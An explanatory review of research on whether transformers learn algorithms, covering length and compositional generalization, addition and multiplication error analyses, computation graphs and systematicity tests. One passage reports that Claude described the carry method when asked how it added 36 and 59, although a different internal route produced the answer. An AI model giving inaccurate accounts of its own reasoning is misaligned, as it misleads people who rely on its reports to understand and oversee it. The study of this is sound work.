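# Length and compositional generalization failures as tests of whether transformers learned algorithms

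## What does it mean to say that a transformer learned an algorithm?

Transformers are the neural networks behind current language models. A transformer can often add numbers or solve puzzles of the sizes in its training data, but fail when the numbers are longer or familiar steps are combined in new ways. Many researchers conclude from such failures that the network never learned the procedure and only matched patterns in its training data. Whether that follows depends on what counts as learning a procedure and on what else can make a system fail on a long problem.

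### From text to answer

A language model takes in and produces tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. Bie, Dick and colleagues explain in *AI-rithmetic* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) splits a run of digits into groups of three from the left. A 40-digit number therefore enters the network as thirteen triples and one leftover digit. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a fixed stack of layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. One run through the stack, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every possible next token. The system then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts the next pass.

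During training, the network does the same prediction task on existing text. After each batch of predictions, an optimization program adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what the layers compute, to make the tokens that came next in the text more probable. Nobody writes a rule for addition into the weights, so if a network contains one, these adjustments produced it, and researchers have to find out afterwards what it is.

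A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so one forward pass can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence, however long the input. A network's capacity is the largest problem depth that it can handle exactly in one pass. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) describes a way around this limit: the model runs again for every token it produces, so generation works as an outer loop around the layers. A chain of thought uses this loop by having the model write intermediate steps before its answer, so that each step becomes input to later passes. It is called a scratchpad when developers train the model to write the steps in a fixed format. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to write long chains of thought.

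Researchers test a trained model on new instances of the same range and kind as its training data (in-distribution) and on instances of a different range or kind (out-of-distribution). In a typical set-up, *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trains on binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits, tests on lengths from 20 to 60, and counts an answer as correct only if all of it is right. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) treats generalization to new strings and to longer strings as separate axes that interact. In its analysis, lengthening the training examples can be exponentially more efficient than adding more of them.

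### Four ways to add two numbers

Column addition is a good test case because the procedure is short. You write the numbers one above the other with the units aligned. Starting at the right, you add the two digits in each column plus any carried 1, write down the last digit of the result, and carry a 1 to the next column if the result exceeds 9. The same rule applies in every column, so it works for numbers of any length. Suppose a system was trained on sums of up to 20 digits, and consider four mechanisms it might contain.

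A transformer that adds correctly might be using a table of stored sums. Numbers below 100 form only 10,000 pairs, and training can cover them all. Five-digit addition has 10 billion possible questions, and the training runs in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) covered far less than 1% of them. At 20 digits there are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs, so a random question will almost never be in the table. Still, real models do show signs of storage. In *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021), OpenAI's GPT-3 correctly answered 12345678 + 87654321, a sum that probably appears often on the internet, with a row of nines. When the last digit of the second number was removed, it wrongly gave a row of nines again. But *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1, which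 suggests that it was calculating rather than looking up the answer.

A second possibility is that the model learned a set of partial rules. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out steps, one path estimates the rough size of the sum and another works out its last digit exactly. Together these are enough for small sums. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the estimate is "somewhere in the nineties", the answer must be 95. For 40-digit numbers, the estimate would have to be right to within ten in about 10⁴⁰, and a rougher one would leave most of the middle digits undetermined. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the carry method, so a model's own account is poor evidence of the procedure it used.

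The other two systems do carry out column addition. One can handle at most 20 columns. The other has no such limit, but it makes a mistake in one column out of every thousand on average and never corrects it. Such a mistake is an execution error. If these errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct sum of n columns is 0.999ⁿ.

| What is inside | Sums of numbers below 100 | New 20-digit sums | 40-digit sums | Carries out column addition? |
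|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of stored sums | all correct, if training covered every pair | almost none correct | none correct | no |
| Rough size plus last digit | all correct | almost none correct | almost none correct | no |
| Carry procedure, room for 20 columns | all correct | all correct | none correct | yes, up to its limit |
| Carry procedure, one slip per 1,000 columns | 99.8% correct | 98% correct | 96% correct | yes, with slips |

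Unseen 20-digit sums, which lie within the trained range, are enough to rule out the table of sums and the partial rules. In this example, the only new failures on the 40-digit test come from the two systems that follow the procedure. The limited adder gets every 40-digit sum wrong and the adder that slips gets one in 25 wrong, so both fail on a strict standard.

Real models do not fit neatly into these four types. Bie and colleagues tested seven models, the newest from 2025, on a hundred random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy dropped well below 100% in all of them except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that usually ran a short program to get the sum. In one kind of mistake, a misalignment error, the model shifts one number sideways before adding. In another, a close carry error, it carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. Together,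 these two kinds accounted for 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those of GPT-5. Bie and colleagues found that the close carry errors often fit well with a statistical model in which each close carry has the same independent chance p of going wrong, so the chance of getting all n of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ.

Although that looks like the adder that slips, the carry errors fit partial rules at least as well as they fit a noisy carry procedure. An adder that slips at random would also get the carry wrong from columns that add up to 4 or 15. These models got the carry wrong much more often at the borderline between carrying and not carrying, where a slightly inaccurate estimate of the sum would cause errors. Bie and colleagues conclude that the models rely on error-prone strategies and have not found a reliable implementation of addition.

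### Generalization, shortcuts and search

Length generalization means solving problems longer than any seen in training. Zhou and colleagues give the example of training on 10-digit sums and testing on 20-digit ones. Compositional generalization means solving problems that combine parts in new ways, where each part appeared in training. A model that has seen sums like 27 + 48 and differences like 91 − 36, but never both in one expression, would generalize compositionally if it solved 27 + 48 − 36.

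A rule that a model uses instead of the general procedure is usually called a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. The network classified the pictures by position rather than shape, and its accuracy fell to chance once the two no longer went together. The paper defines shortcuts as rules that succeed on in-distribution tests and fail on out-of-distribution ones. That definition is harmless for many purposes, but it would make the argument here circular, because every out-of-distribution failure by a model that does well in-distribution would count as a shortcut, whatever happened inside the network. It is better to define a shortcut by how it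 works, as a rule that gives right answers on the training distribution without carrying out the general procedure. A learned algorithm is then an internal procedure whose steps produce the right answer for every instance within stated limits of memory and depth. By these definitions, the adder with 20 columns has learned an algorithm.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) distinguish planning, which is deciding what steps to take and in what order, from execution, which is carrying them out. Column addition is all execution, because the rule fixes every step. But if the task is to find which numbers in a list of thirty add up to exactly 1,000, there is no simple rule for which number to pick first. The obvious approach is to try combinations and check their totals. This is an example of search, which means generating several candidate steps or solutions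 and choosing among them by testing them against a goal.

What counts as search is unsettled. johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, objects to picturing search as trying out whole plans. For example, someone planning a grocery trip starts with the tightest constraint, usually the calendar, which rules out most plans before the person considers them. *Searching for Search* goes further and concedes that we do not really know what search is, beyond some clear examples.

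### The inference from failure and its converse

The argument from failed length tests has three steps:

1. A system that learned the algorithm would succeed at every size.
2. The model fails at sizes larger than those in its training.
3. So the model did not learn the algorithm; it matched patterns.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) drew a conclusion of this kind in *Faith and Fate* from experiments on multiplication and two other tasks. Wei takes the strictest position in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026). Wei argues that when a rule has no exceptions, as with addition, any accuracy below 100% proves that the model has not learned the rule, only a statistical pattern that correlates with the right answers.

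Perhaps not, but the same child will sometimes get a 40-digit sum wrong, and nobody infers that the child has been matching patterns. Premise 1 is false of both the adder that makes occasional mistakes and the adder with 20 columns. Wei can reply that learning a rule means agreeing with it on every input of every length. Wei's own network supports holding models to this stricter standard. It applies one local rule at every digit position and repeats it until the answer settles, and after training on 16-digit numbers it added million-digit numbers without error. But its success depends on taking more steps for longer inputs, which a transformer cannot do in a single forward pass. And if learning requires perfection at all lengths, a failure shows only that the model is imperfect, so the second half of step 3, that it matched patterns, no longer follows.

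A model can also fail without having memorized anything. If it shifts one number by a column and then adds without error, it gets the wrong answer by following a fully general procedure other than addition.

Zhou and colleagues require less than Wei does. They treat length generalization as an indication that a model has learned the correct algorithm, but they do not expect it to be perfect, given noisy training and finite numerical precision. One can repair premise 1 similarly by saying that a system that learned the algorithm would succeed at every size within its limits, apart from slips. Anyone who uses the argument then needs to know the limits and the rate of slips. With a constant, independent slip rate, doubling the length squares the accuracy, so 98% becomes 96% and 90% becomes 81%. A fall from 98% to 5% when the length doubles cannot come from constant slips, though it could still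 come from a memory limit or from a slip rate that rises with length.

The converse inference is that a model that succeeds at larger sizes must have learned the algorithm, because a pattern matcher would fail there. This inference also has a counterexample. Consider a rule that works out each digit of a sum using only its own column and the three columns to the right. It goes wrong only when those three columns each add up to 9 and a carry arrives from beyond them, which happens in about one of every 2,000 columns if the digits are random. The rule therefore gets about 99% of random 20-digit sums and 98% of random 40-digit sums right, yet it fails on 5555555555 + 4444444445. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* reports that its first model failed on cascading carries. Such cases had to be added to the training data because the longest cascades appear in only about 3 of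 every 10,000 random 10-digit questions. More generally, a handful of right answers at a new length is weak evidence because many different rules can agree on any finite set of answers.

Length tests seem to bear on a dispute about whether a very good predictor of text must contain search. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, points out that predicting text can be harder than writing it. A person can multiply two primes and write the product before the factors, but whoever predicts the text must factor the product. One commenter replied that there is no reason to think existing architectures can ever get that good at prediction. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue that search tends to generalize well across diverse environments, because a system that searches can work out the best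 action for each new case, whereas fixed heuristics have to suit every case in advance. Failure on new and harder cases may therefore suggest that search is absent, but it can't establish this, because Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure and not by its input-output behavior. An optimizer, in their sense, searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly within it. This definition excludes a table with a separate stored answer for every input, however good its answers are. It includes a network that searches only a few steps deep, even though that network may fail on every problem that needs more steps, just as the adder with 20 columns fails on the twenty-first.

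## What did the experiments on multiplication, logic puzzles and dynamic programming find?

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 between January and May 2023 on multiplication, logic grid puzzles and a small optimization problem. They hypothesized that transformers solve such problems by matching them to pieces of worked solutions in the training data, and so fail when a problem needs pieces that the data rarely contain. The models are several generations old, but the paper is still useful for examining whether failure implies pattern matching, because it supports that inference with several kinds of evidence besides falling accuracy.

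### Calculations drawn as graphs

Dziri and colleagues draw each run of a procedure as a computation graph so that they can compare different kinds of problems. Every value is a node, and links run from the inputs of an operation to its result. In a simple version of the graph for 7 × 49, the starting nodes are the digits 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, which splits into a last digit of 3 and a carry of 6. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, adding the carry gives 34, and writing the 3 after 34 gives 343.

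A node's layer number is the length of the longest path that leads to it from an input. Here 63 and 28 are in layer 1, the 3 and the carried 6 in layer 2, 34 in layer 3 and 343 in layer 4. The graph's reasoning depth is its highest layer number, here 4, and indicates how many steps have to happen one after another. Reasoning width is the most common value of the shortest distance between a node and the inputs. It is meant to capture how many values the solver must hold at once, so the definition is a little awkward, because it uses a distance instead of a count. Average parallelism, which is easier to interpret, is the number of nodes divided by the depth, here 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25. Longer factors make the graph both deeper and wider.

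In a logic grid puzzle, several people live in a row of houses, and the solver uses clues to work out details such as who lives where and who owns which car. A typical clue is that the owner of the Toyota lives directly to the left of the owner of the Ford. The clues are the starting nodes of the graph, and partly filled tables are the later nodes. Dziri and colleagues generated the graphs with a program that always fills the cell for which it needs the fewest clues. Finding the right clues to combine takes search, but a model trained on the written solutions sees only the combinations that worked.

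The third task gives the model a list of integers between −5 and 5 and asks for the selection with the highest sum in which no two numbers are neighbors. For [3, 2, −1, 5, 4] the answer is 3 and 5, with a sum of 8. This looks like a search problem, and a list of 40 numbers does allow about 268 million selections without neighbors. Dynamic programming, which solves a problem by storing the answers to its smaller parts, makes the search unnecessary. It starts at the right end of the list and stores the best sum for each remaining stretch. If a_i is the number in position i and dp_i the best sum from that position onward, the rule is

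dp_i = max(dp_{i+1}, a_i + dp_{i+2}, 0).

The solver either skips the number and keeps the best sum from the next position, or takes it and must skip its neighbor. The zero covers the case where taking nothing is best.

| Stretch of the list | Best sum if the solver skips its first number | Best sum if the solver takes it | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 5, 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| −1, 5, 4 | 5 | −1 + 4 = 3 | 5 |
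| 2, −1, 5, 4 | 5 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 7 |
| 3, 2, −1, 5, 4 | 7 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 8 |

The solver then goes through the list from left to right and takes a number if doing so yields the stored value and the previous number was not taken. It takes the 3. The 2 would also yield its stored value, since 2 + 5 = 7, but it is next to the 3, so the solver skips it. It also skips −1, takes 5 and leaves out 4, which is next to the 5. The number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the list, and no step involves a guess, so the task consists entirely of executing the procedure. A simpler rule, always taking the largest number still allowed, also finds 8 here, but on [4, 5, 4] it takes the 5 and misses the two 4s, which have a larger sum.

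### Near-perfect inside the training range

When the prompt contained only the question, ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time and GPT-4 did so 59% of the time. Accuracy on all three tasks dropped to almost zero as the problems grew. Adding a few solved questions to the prompt barely helped. Examples with worked steps raised GPT-4's accuracy at most sizes, but accuracy still fell to zero on the largest problems.

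To test whether the models had failed because they had seen too few similar problems, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, training it further on examples of a single task. They used about 1.8 million multiplication questions, 142,000 dynamic programming questions and 41,000 puzzles. The multiplication questions covered nearly every pair of factors with up to four and two digits, or up to three digits each, and the dynamic programming questions covered nearly every list of up to five numbers. They kept back a tenth of the questions for validation and a tenth for testing. GPT-3 was close to perfect on test questions within the trained range, but its accuracy collapsed beyond it, for example on lists of six to ten numbers. The same happened when they trained it only on questions with shallower or narrower graphs and tested it on deeper or wider ones.

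The high accuracy inside the range is weaker evidence of a learned algorithm than it seems. The full set of products of three-digit numbers contains both 123 × 456 and 456 × 123. If the test questions are a random tenth of the set, most of them also appear in the training data with the factors reversed. GPT-3 could answer those by recalling the product and ignoring the order of the factors.

Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on scratchpads, with multiplication problems limited to three digits by two. The model was again nearly perfect in-distribution but failed on wider or deeper graphs. They concluded that GPT-3 could not learn the underlying rules even when the training text included every step.

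But the multiplication scratchpads did not state every step. They work out each partial product digit by digit, with its carries, and then add the partial products in a single line without showing the carries. In a sample scratchpad for 35 × 90, that line is just 0 + 3150 = 3150, while longer factors produce more and longer terms. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a network with six layers and about 10.6 million weights that fails at this final addition. It got one-digit products right, put the correct number of zeros after them and could add two numbers almost perfectly. However, it got none of the multi-digit products right when it had to add as many as nine terms in one line. GPT-3 is vastly larger, so this result proves nothing about it, but it suggests that GPT-3's accuracy may have collapsed because one line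 of the scratchpad required more computation than the network could do without intermediate steps. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of writing out the steps might give different results.

Longer training did not help either. Some small networks begin to generalize long after they have fitted their training data, which researchers call grokking. Dziri and colleagues looked for this by training GPT-3 on multiplication questions for 420,000 steps, which cost $50,000, and on scratchpads for 30,000 steps, which cost $40,000. Accuracy outside the trained range did not improve. Covering all products up to five digits by five would have taken 9.1 billion examples and, by their estimate, cost about $12 million without scratchpads or $700 million with them. GPT-3 therefore never trained on a factor of more than four digits. That is a narrow range to generalize from, especially if longer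 training examples help far more than additional short ones, as Henry and colleagues' analysis suggests.

Another possible cause of the failures was the way the model splits numbers into tokens. To test this, Dziri and colleagues trained a smaller model, GPT2-XL, from scratch on 90 million multiplication examples with factors of up to four digits, using one token for each digit. It failed even on three-digit factors, well within its training range. The experiment provides little evidence about generalization because the model never learned the task.

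The training method may have caused the failure on multiplication. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* reports that networks with 2 to 12 layers all stayed below 1% accuracy on products of two four-digit numbers after standard fine-tuning. It also reports that a two-layer network reached 99% without writing out any steps when researchers added one further training objective. Two layers were therefore enough for the task, but standard fine-tuning had failed to produce a solution. The 99% result covers only four-digit factors, so it doesn't show whether that network could multiply longer numbers.

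### Digits that are easy to guess

Even when a whole answer was wrong, some of its digits were often right. Dziri and colleagues predicted which ones with a measure called relative information gain. It is based on entropy, written H, which is the uncertainty about a value in bits; a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. The measure is the share of the uncertainty that X removes:

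RelativeIG(Y, X) = (H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y).

It is 0 if X reveals nothing about Y and 1 if X settles it.

If the last digits of two factors are random, the last digit of their product has an entropy of about 3.03 bits. That is less than for ten equally likely digits, because 0 comes up 27% of the time and 1 only 4% of the time. If the last digit of one factor is known to be 0, the product must end in 0, but if it is 7, all ten endings are still equally likely. On average, knowing one factor's last digit leaves about 2.36 bits, so the relative information gain is (3.03 − 2.36) / 3.03, or about 0.22. Knowing the last digits of both factors leaves no uncertainty, so the gain is 1.

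The first digits of two factors give an information gain of 0.79 for the first digit of their product. No pair of input digits gives more than about 0.11 for the second-to-last digit. A model that has learned only the strong correlations should therefore get both ends of the answer right and the middle wrong, which is roughly what Dziri and colleagues observed. They conclude that the models map a few input digits directly to an output digit, which creates a false impression of multi-step reasoning.

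Getting the last digit right doesn't show that a model learned a shortcut, because long multiplication also computes that digit from only the last digits of the factors. Getting the first digit right is better evidence of a shortcut, because long multiplication reaches that digit only after all the carries. Even so, a model that follows the procedure but gets a carry wrong in a middle column will usually still get the first digit right, since such an error rarely changes it.

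The dynamic programming task shows more clearly how much a local rule can get right. Whether the first number belongs in the selection depends in principle on the whole list, but the first three numbers alone give a gain of 0.97. The models were most accurate on that first choice, as the measure predicted. In the middle of a ten-number list, a number and its two neighbors give a gain of about 0.8. A rule based only on a number and its neighbors would get many positions right, but fewer and fewer complete lists as the lists grew. This is consistent with the collapse on longer lists, without assuming that the models computed the stored sums in the table above.

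### Pieces of solutions in the training data

The most direct test of the pattern-matching hypothesis compares the graphs of test problems with those in the training data. Dziri and colleagues define the full computation of a node as the part of the graph containing the node and everything it depends on. In 7 × 49, the full computation of the carried 6 consists of 7, 9, 63 and 6. The same piece appears in the graph of 7 × 29 and of every other problem that begins by multiplying a 7 by a 9. They counted how often such pieces occurred in the training data. For both multiplication and dynamic programming, pieces from test problems the model solved were significantly more frequent there than pieces from problems it failed.

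*Faith and Fate* calls the suspected mechanism linearized subgraph matching, in which the model recognizes familiar pieces of solutions and strings them together as text. The paper says only that the correlation suggests pattern matching "may be the cause" of the correct answers.

One alternative explanation is that frequent pieces also tend to be easier. Dziri and colleagues compared pieces of the same depth, which removes one source of difficulty, but pieces of equal depth can still involve different numbers of carries. *Close enough?* (2026) measured the effect of carries in Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model. Among products of the same size, accuracy fell steadily as the number of carries rose, except for three-digit by four-digit products, where there were too few cases without carries to compare.

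Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, predict accuracy from a single measure of difficulty. This measure, arithmetic load, is the total number of digits in the two factors multiplied by the number of nonzero digits. For 47 × 36 it is 4 × 4 = 16, and for 40 × 30 it is 4 × 2 = 8. Arithmetic load explained more than half of the variation in accuracy across several model families, whether the question came as text, as a picture or as sound. The models could read the digits almost perfectly in every format, so the errors came from the calculation. Balter and colleagues point out that independent slips in the small operations would make accuracy fall as the load rises, even without pattern matching.

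Round numbers like 40 and 30 are easier to calculate with than 47 and 36, but they are probably also more common in ordinary text. Arithmetic load and frequency may therefore overlap, which makes it hard to tell which explains the results. An experiment could separate them by training a network on data in which some hard pieces are common and some easy ones are rare. *Faith and Fate* does not do this, so its comparison leaves the cause open.

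### Mistakes in the written steps

Scratchpads also show where a solution goes wrong. Dziri and colleagues compared the steps a model wrote against the correct computation graph and sorted each node into one of four categories.

| Category | Meaning | Example from 7 × 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | The node and everything before it are right | 7 × 9 = 63 |
| Local error | The inputs are right but the result is wrong | 7 × 9 = 64 |
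| Propagation error | The operation is right but an input is wrong | After carrying 5 by mistake, 28 + 5 = 33 |
| Restoration error | The value is right although the operation does not produce it | After carrying 5 by mistake, 28 + 5 = 34 |

Dziri and colleagues analyzed the errors of GPT-4 with worked examples in its prompt and of GPT-3 after fine-tuning on scratchpads. Almost all nodes in the first layers of the computation graph were fully correct, but the share dropped toward zero in deeper layers. Propagation errors, which carry over wrong values from earlier steps, were usually more common than local errors, which arise in the step itself. Dziri and colleagues took this as a sign that the models could perform single steps, perhaps from memory, but could not plan and combine them.

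This reading is hard to accept, because any system that follows a procedure and occasionally makes a mistake would produce the same pattern. If a chain of ten steps has a single mistake at the third, it contains one local error and seven propagation errors. The seven later steps are correct operations on wrong numbers, as you would expect from a model that works from the steps it has written. *Faith and Fate* also proves, without assuming anything about pattern matching, that small independent errors make the chance of a correct answer shrink exponentially with the length of the problem.

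Restoration errors are stronger evidence against the idea that the models followed the procedure. They were common in the puzzles and in dynamic programming but rare in multiplication, though the final answers there showed a similar pattern. The scratchpad training did not include four-digit by two-digit problems, and 82.3% of the correct answers to them came after at least one error in the written steps. If the model had calculated its answers from those steps, most of these errors should have made the answer wrong. Dziri and colleagues suggest that the model may have seen many of the questions and their answers during its original training, but seen the intermediate steps less often.

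Dziri and colleagues count a value as wrong if it does not appear in their reference graph, so they would also record errors for a model that used a different but valid series of steps. It is unclear how many of the 82.3% are of this kind.

A more recent experiment undermines the explanation from memory. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) had language models add random numbers of 5 to 35 digits by applying a given rule repeatedly and recording the state after every step. One model recorded the correct digit in only 14.2% of steps and the correct carry in 49.4%, about as often as if it had always written the same carry. It still got 594 sums right, but only 28 of those answers matched the result of its last recorded step. Since there were only a hundred problems at each length, most of these sums had ten digits or more, so the model cannot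 have recalled them from memory and must have worked them out in some way that its written steps did not show. The correct answers in *Faith and Fate* could have come about in the same way.

Dziri and colleagues list as a limitation that they had no access to the OpenAI models' activations, which are the numbers that the layers compute while processing a text. Examining these could have settled whether the models had learned algorithms. Without them, the researchers could not check which earlier tokens a model used when it wrote an answer. They also fine-tuned only GPT-3 on all three tasks, so the contrast between success inside the trained range and failure outside it comes from one model.

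### The same tasks on other architectures

Zubić, Soldá and colleagues (2024) tested state-space models as well as transformers on the three tasks in *Limits of Deep Learning*. A transformer can access every earlier token, whereas a state-space model processes the text in order and keeps only a fixed-size summary. The models included two state-space models with just under three billion weights each, Mamba and S4-H3, and a seven-billion-weight hybrid of the two designs, Jamba. On products of a four-digit and a three-digit number, GPT-4 got about 27% right and Jamba 17%. No model, including the newer GPT-4o with a chain of thought, could solve five-digit by five-digit products. Writing out steps helped on all the tasks, but accuracy still fell on larger problems.

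The errors also resembled those found earlier. Mamba usually got the first and last digits of a product right, and propagation errors were two to four times as common as local errors. In one example, S4-H3 multiplied 9 by 63, worked out 9 × 3 = 27 and then carried 3 instead of 2. It did the remaining addition correctly but got the middle digit wrong because of the carry. Zubić and colleagues take such cases as evidence that the models struggle with multi-step reasoning, although this one looks like a single slip in an otherwise correct calculation.

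Zubić and colleagues' repetition of the experiments makes it unlikely that the failures are peculiar to transformers. It adds little to the case for pattern matching, because they prompted already trained models instead of training them on a known range of problems, so nobody can say which test problems were out-of-distribution.

Zubić and colleagues also prove a theorem about composing two functions, such as finding a person's father and then the father's birthday. Suppose a one-layer state-space model keeps a summary of d numbers with p bits each and has to handle n people. If (d² + d)p is less than half of n log n, the model will answer wrongly at least one time in six, because the summary can't hold enough information. The theorem doesn't explain the scores in the experiments, because those models have many layers, and Zubić and colleagues only conjecture a similar limit for such models.

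### How accurately do models multiply in 2026?

The best models can now multiply much longer numbers without a calculator. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) is an informal test of seven products, from 12 × 12 up to two nine-digit factors, with five attempts at each. In May 2025, no model solved the largest product. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 attempts right. Part of the difference may be an artifact, because the checking program in the earlier run had rounded the expected answer to the largest product.

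Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, ran a stricter test on October 31, 2026, with 20 random products at each of six lengths. He prompted for the exact integer and allowed up to 32,768 tokens per reply, including the chain of thought. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 20.

| Model | 2 digits | 4 digits | 6 digits | 10 digits | 15 digits | 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
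| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 9 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 16 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 16 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 20 | 20 | 15 | 14 | 6 | 7 |
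| Qwen3.5-0.8B, no chain of thought | 15 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Twenty problems are a small sample, since a model with a true success rate of 86% would get all twenty right about one time in twenty. But four models made no mistake in 120 products, and the longest of these were very hard by Balter and colleagues' measure, arithmetic load. In their tests of older models, accuracy often approached zero once the load exceeded 100, the load of two five-digit factors without zeros. Two random 20-digit factors have an average load of more than 1,400.

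Something in these models carries out, over many forward passes, a calculation equivalent to about 400 one-digit multiplications plus the necessary additions. Stored answers cannot explain these results, nor can a rule that determines only the leading and trailing digits of the product. The results contradict the broadest claim in *Faith and Fate*, that step-by-step solutions cannot overcome the limits of producing text one token at a time. Its narrower finding still holds: GPT-3, fine-tuned on short problems, did not generalize to longer ones. The new scores do not show that today's models would do better under the same conditions, because outsiders do not know what lengths of multiplication their training included.

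The weaker models in the table fail in different ways, which the scores don't show. At 20 digits, GLM-5.3 got two products right and Gemma 4 31B got five. All 18 of GLM-5.3's failures came from running out of tokens before reaching an answer, so a larger token budget might have let it solve some of those problems. Gemma's 15 failures were all wrong answers given within the budget, so more tokens would not have fixed them.

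## Do transformers fail when known parts are combined in new ways?

A 40-digit sum takes more steps than a 20-digit one, so a model can fail on it because it runs out of room or because its errors add up. A new combination of familiar parts need not be longer than the training problems. For example, a network trained on "double the number, then reverse its digits" could be tested on "reverse the digits, then double the number". Both tasks take two steps, so extra length cannot explain a failure. Tests on chess positions unlike the training data follow the same idea. Many experiments lengthen problems and recombine their parts at the same time, and Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, object that researchers often conflate the two.

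### The demand for systematicity

The best-known argument about recombination predates transformers. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn observed that people who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity. Someone who had memorized a phrase book could know one sentence without the other, but no native speaker is like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a thought has parts, here John, the girl and loving, and that the mind applies rules to their arrangement, so a mind that can build one arrangement can also build the other. The neural networks of the time did not guarantee systematicity, because a network could represent a whole sentence without representing its parts.

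Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, stress that the systematicity challenge calls for an explanation as well as good behavior. They imagine a language with just four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A system could store them as a list and behave perfectly, and a list is probably the most efficient method for a language that small. But a list doesn't explain why all four sentences should be on it. High test scores alone therefore cannot meet the challenge, although repeated failures on simple variants do count against a claim of systematicity.

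In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether networks can combine known parts in new ways. Their task, SCAN, requires a network to translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. They tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The networks did almost perfectly on a random sample of unseen commands. But when "jump" appeared in training only by itself, the networks almost always failed on "jump twice", even though they had trained on "walk twice" and "run twice".

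In 2023, Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* that a standard transformer could pass such tests after a different kind of training, called meta-learning for compositionality. Each training example is a miniature language. The input gives made-up words and phrases with their meanings, which are rows of colored discs, followed by a new phrase for the network to translate. Four words in each language stand for colors and three for operations. The meanings change from one example to the next, so the network can't rely on a fixed dictionary and has to infer the rules from the input. The three operations in the test languages are shown here with English words in place of the made-up ones.

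| Phrase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| red thrice | red, red, red |
| blue surround red | blue, red, blue |
| blue after red | red, blue |

The examples showed one color word only by itself, as SCAN does with "jump", and the network then had to use that word in a longer phrase. Lake and Baroni reported that their best model was perfectly systematic.

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested that model on close variants of the original phrases, such as "x surround y after z thrice". If red is the color that the examples show only by itself, the model could handle "red surround red after red thrice", which means six red discs. But across all assignments of words to meanings, it got "blue surround red after red thrice" (red, red, red, blue, red, blue) right in only 1,993 of 4,320 cases, or 46%. Changing the order of the examples in the input raised the figure to 64%. Some wrong answers fit another grouping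 of the words, in which blue surrounds everything that follows. Counting those as correct raises the figures to 70% and 86%.

The all-red phrase was a weak test because both groupings produce six red discs, and discs in the wrong order would look the same. The model may therefore have had no reliable rule for this pattern even when it succeeded.

The model failed on other patterns too. Out of 100 randomly generated phrases, it always got 51 right, always got 25 wrong and had mixed results on 24. Accuracy on the "blue surround red" pattern depended on which color the examples showed only by itself, ranging from 16% for yellow to 62% for green. There is no reason for a general procedure to be less accurate for one color than another, though it might well fail more often on longer phrases.

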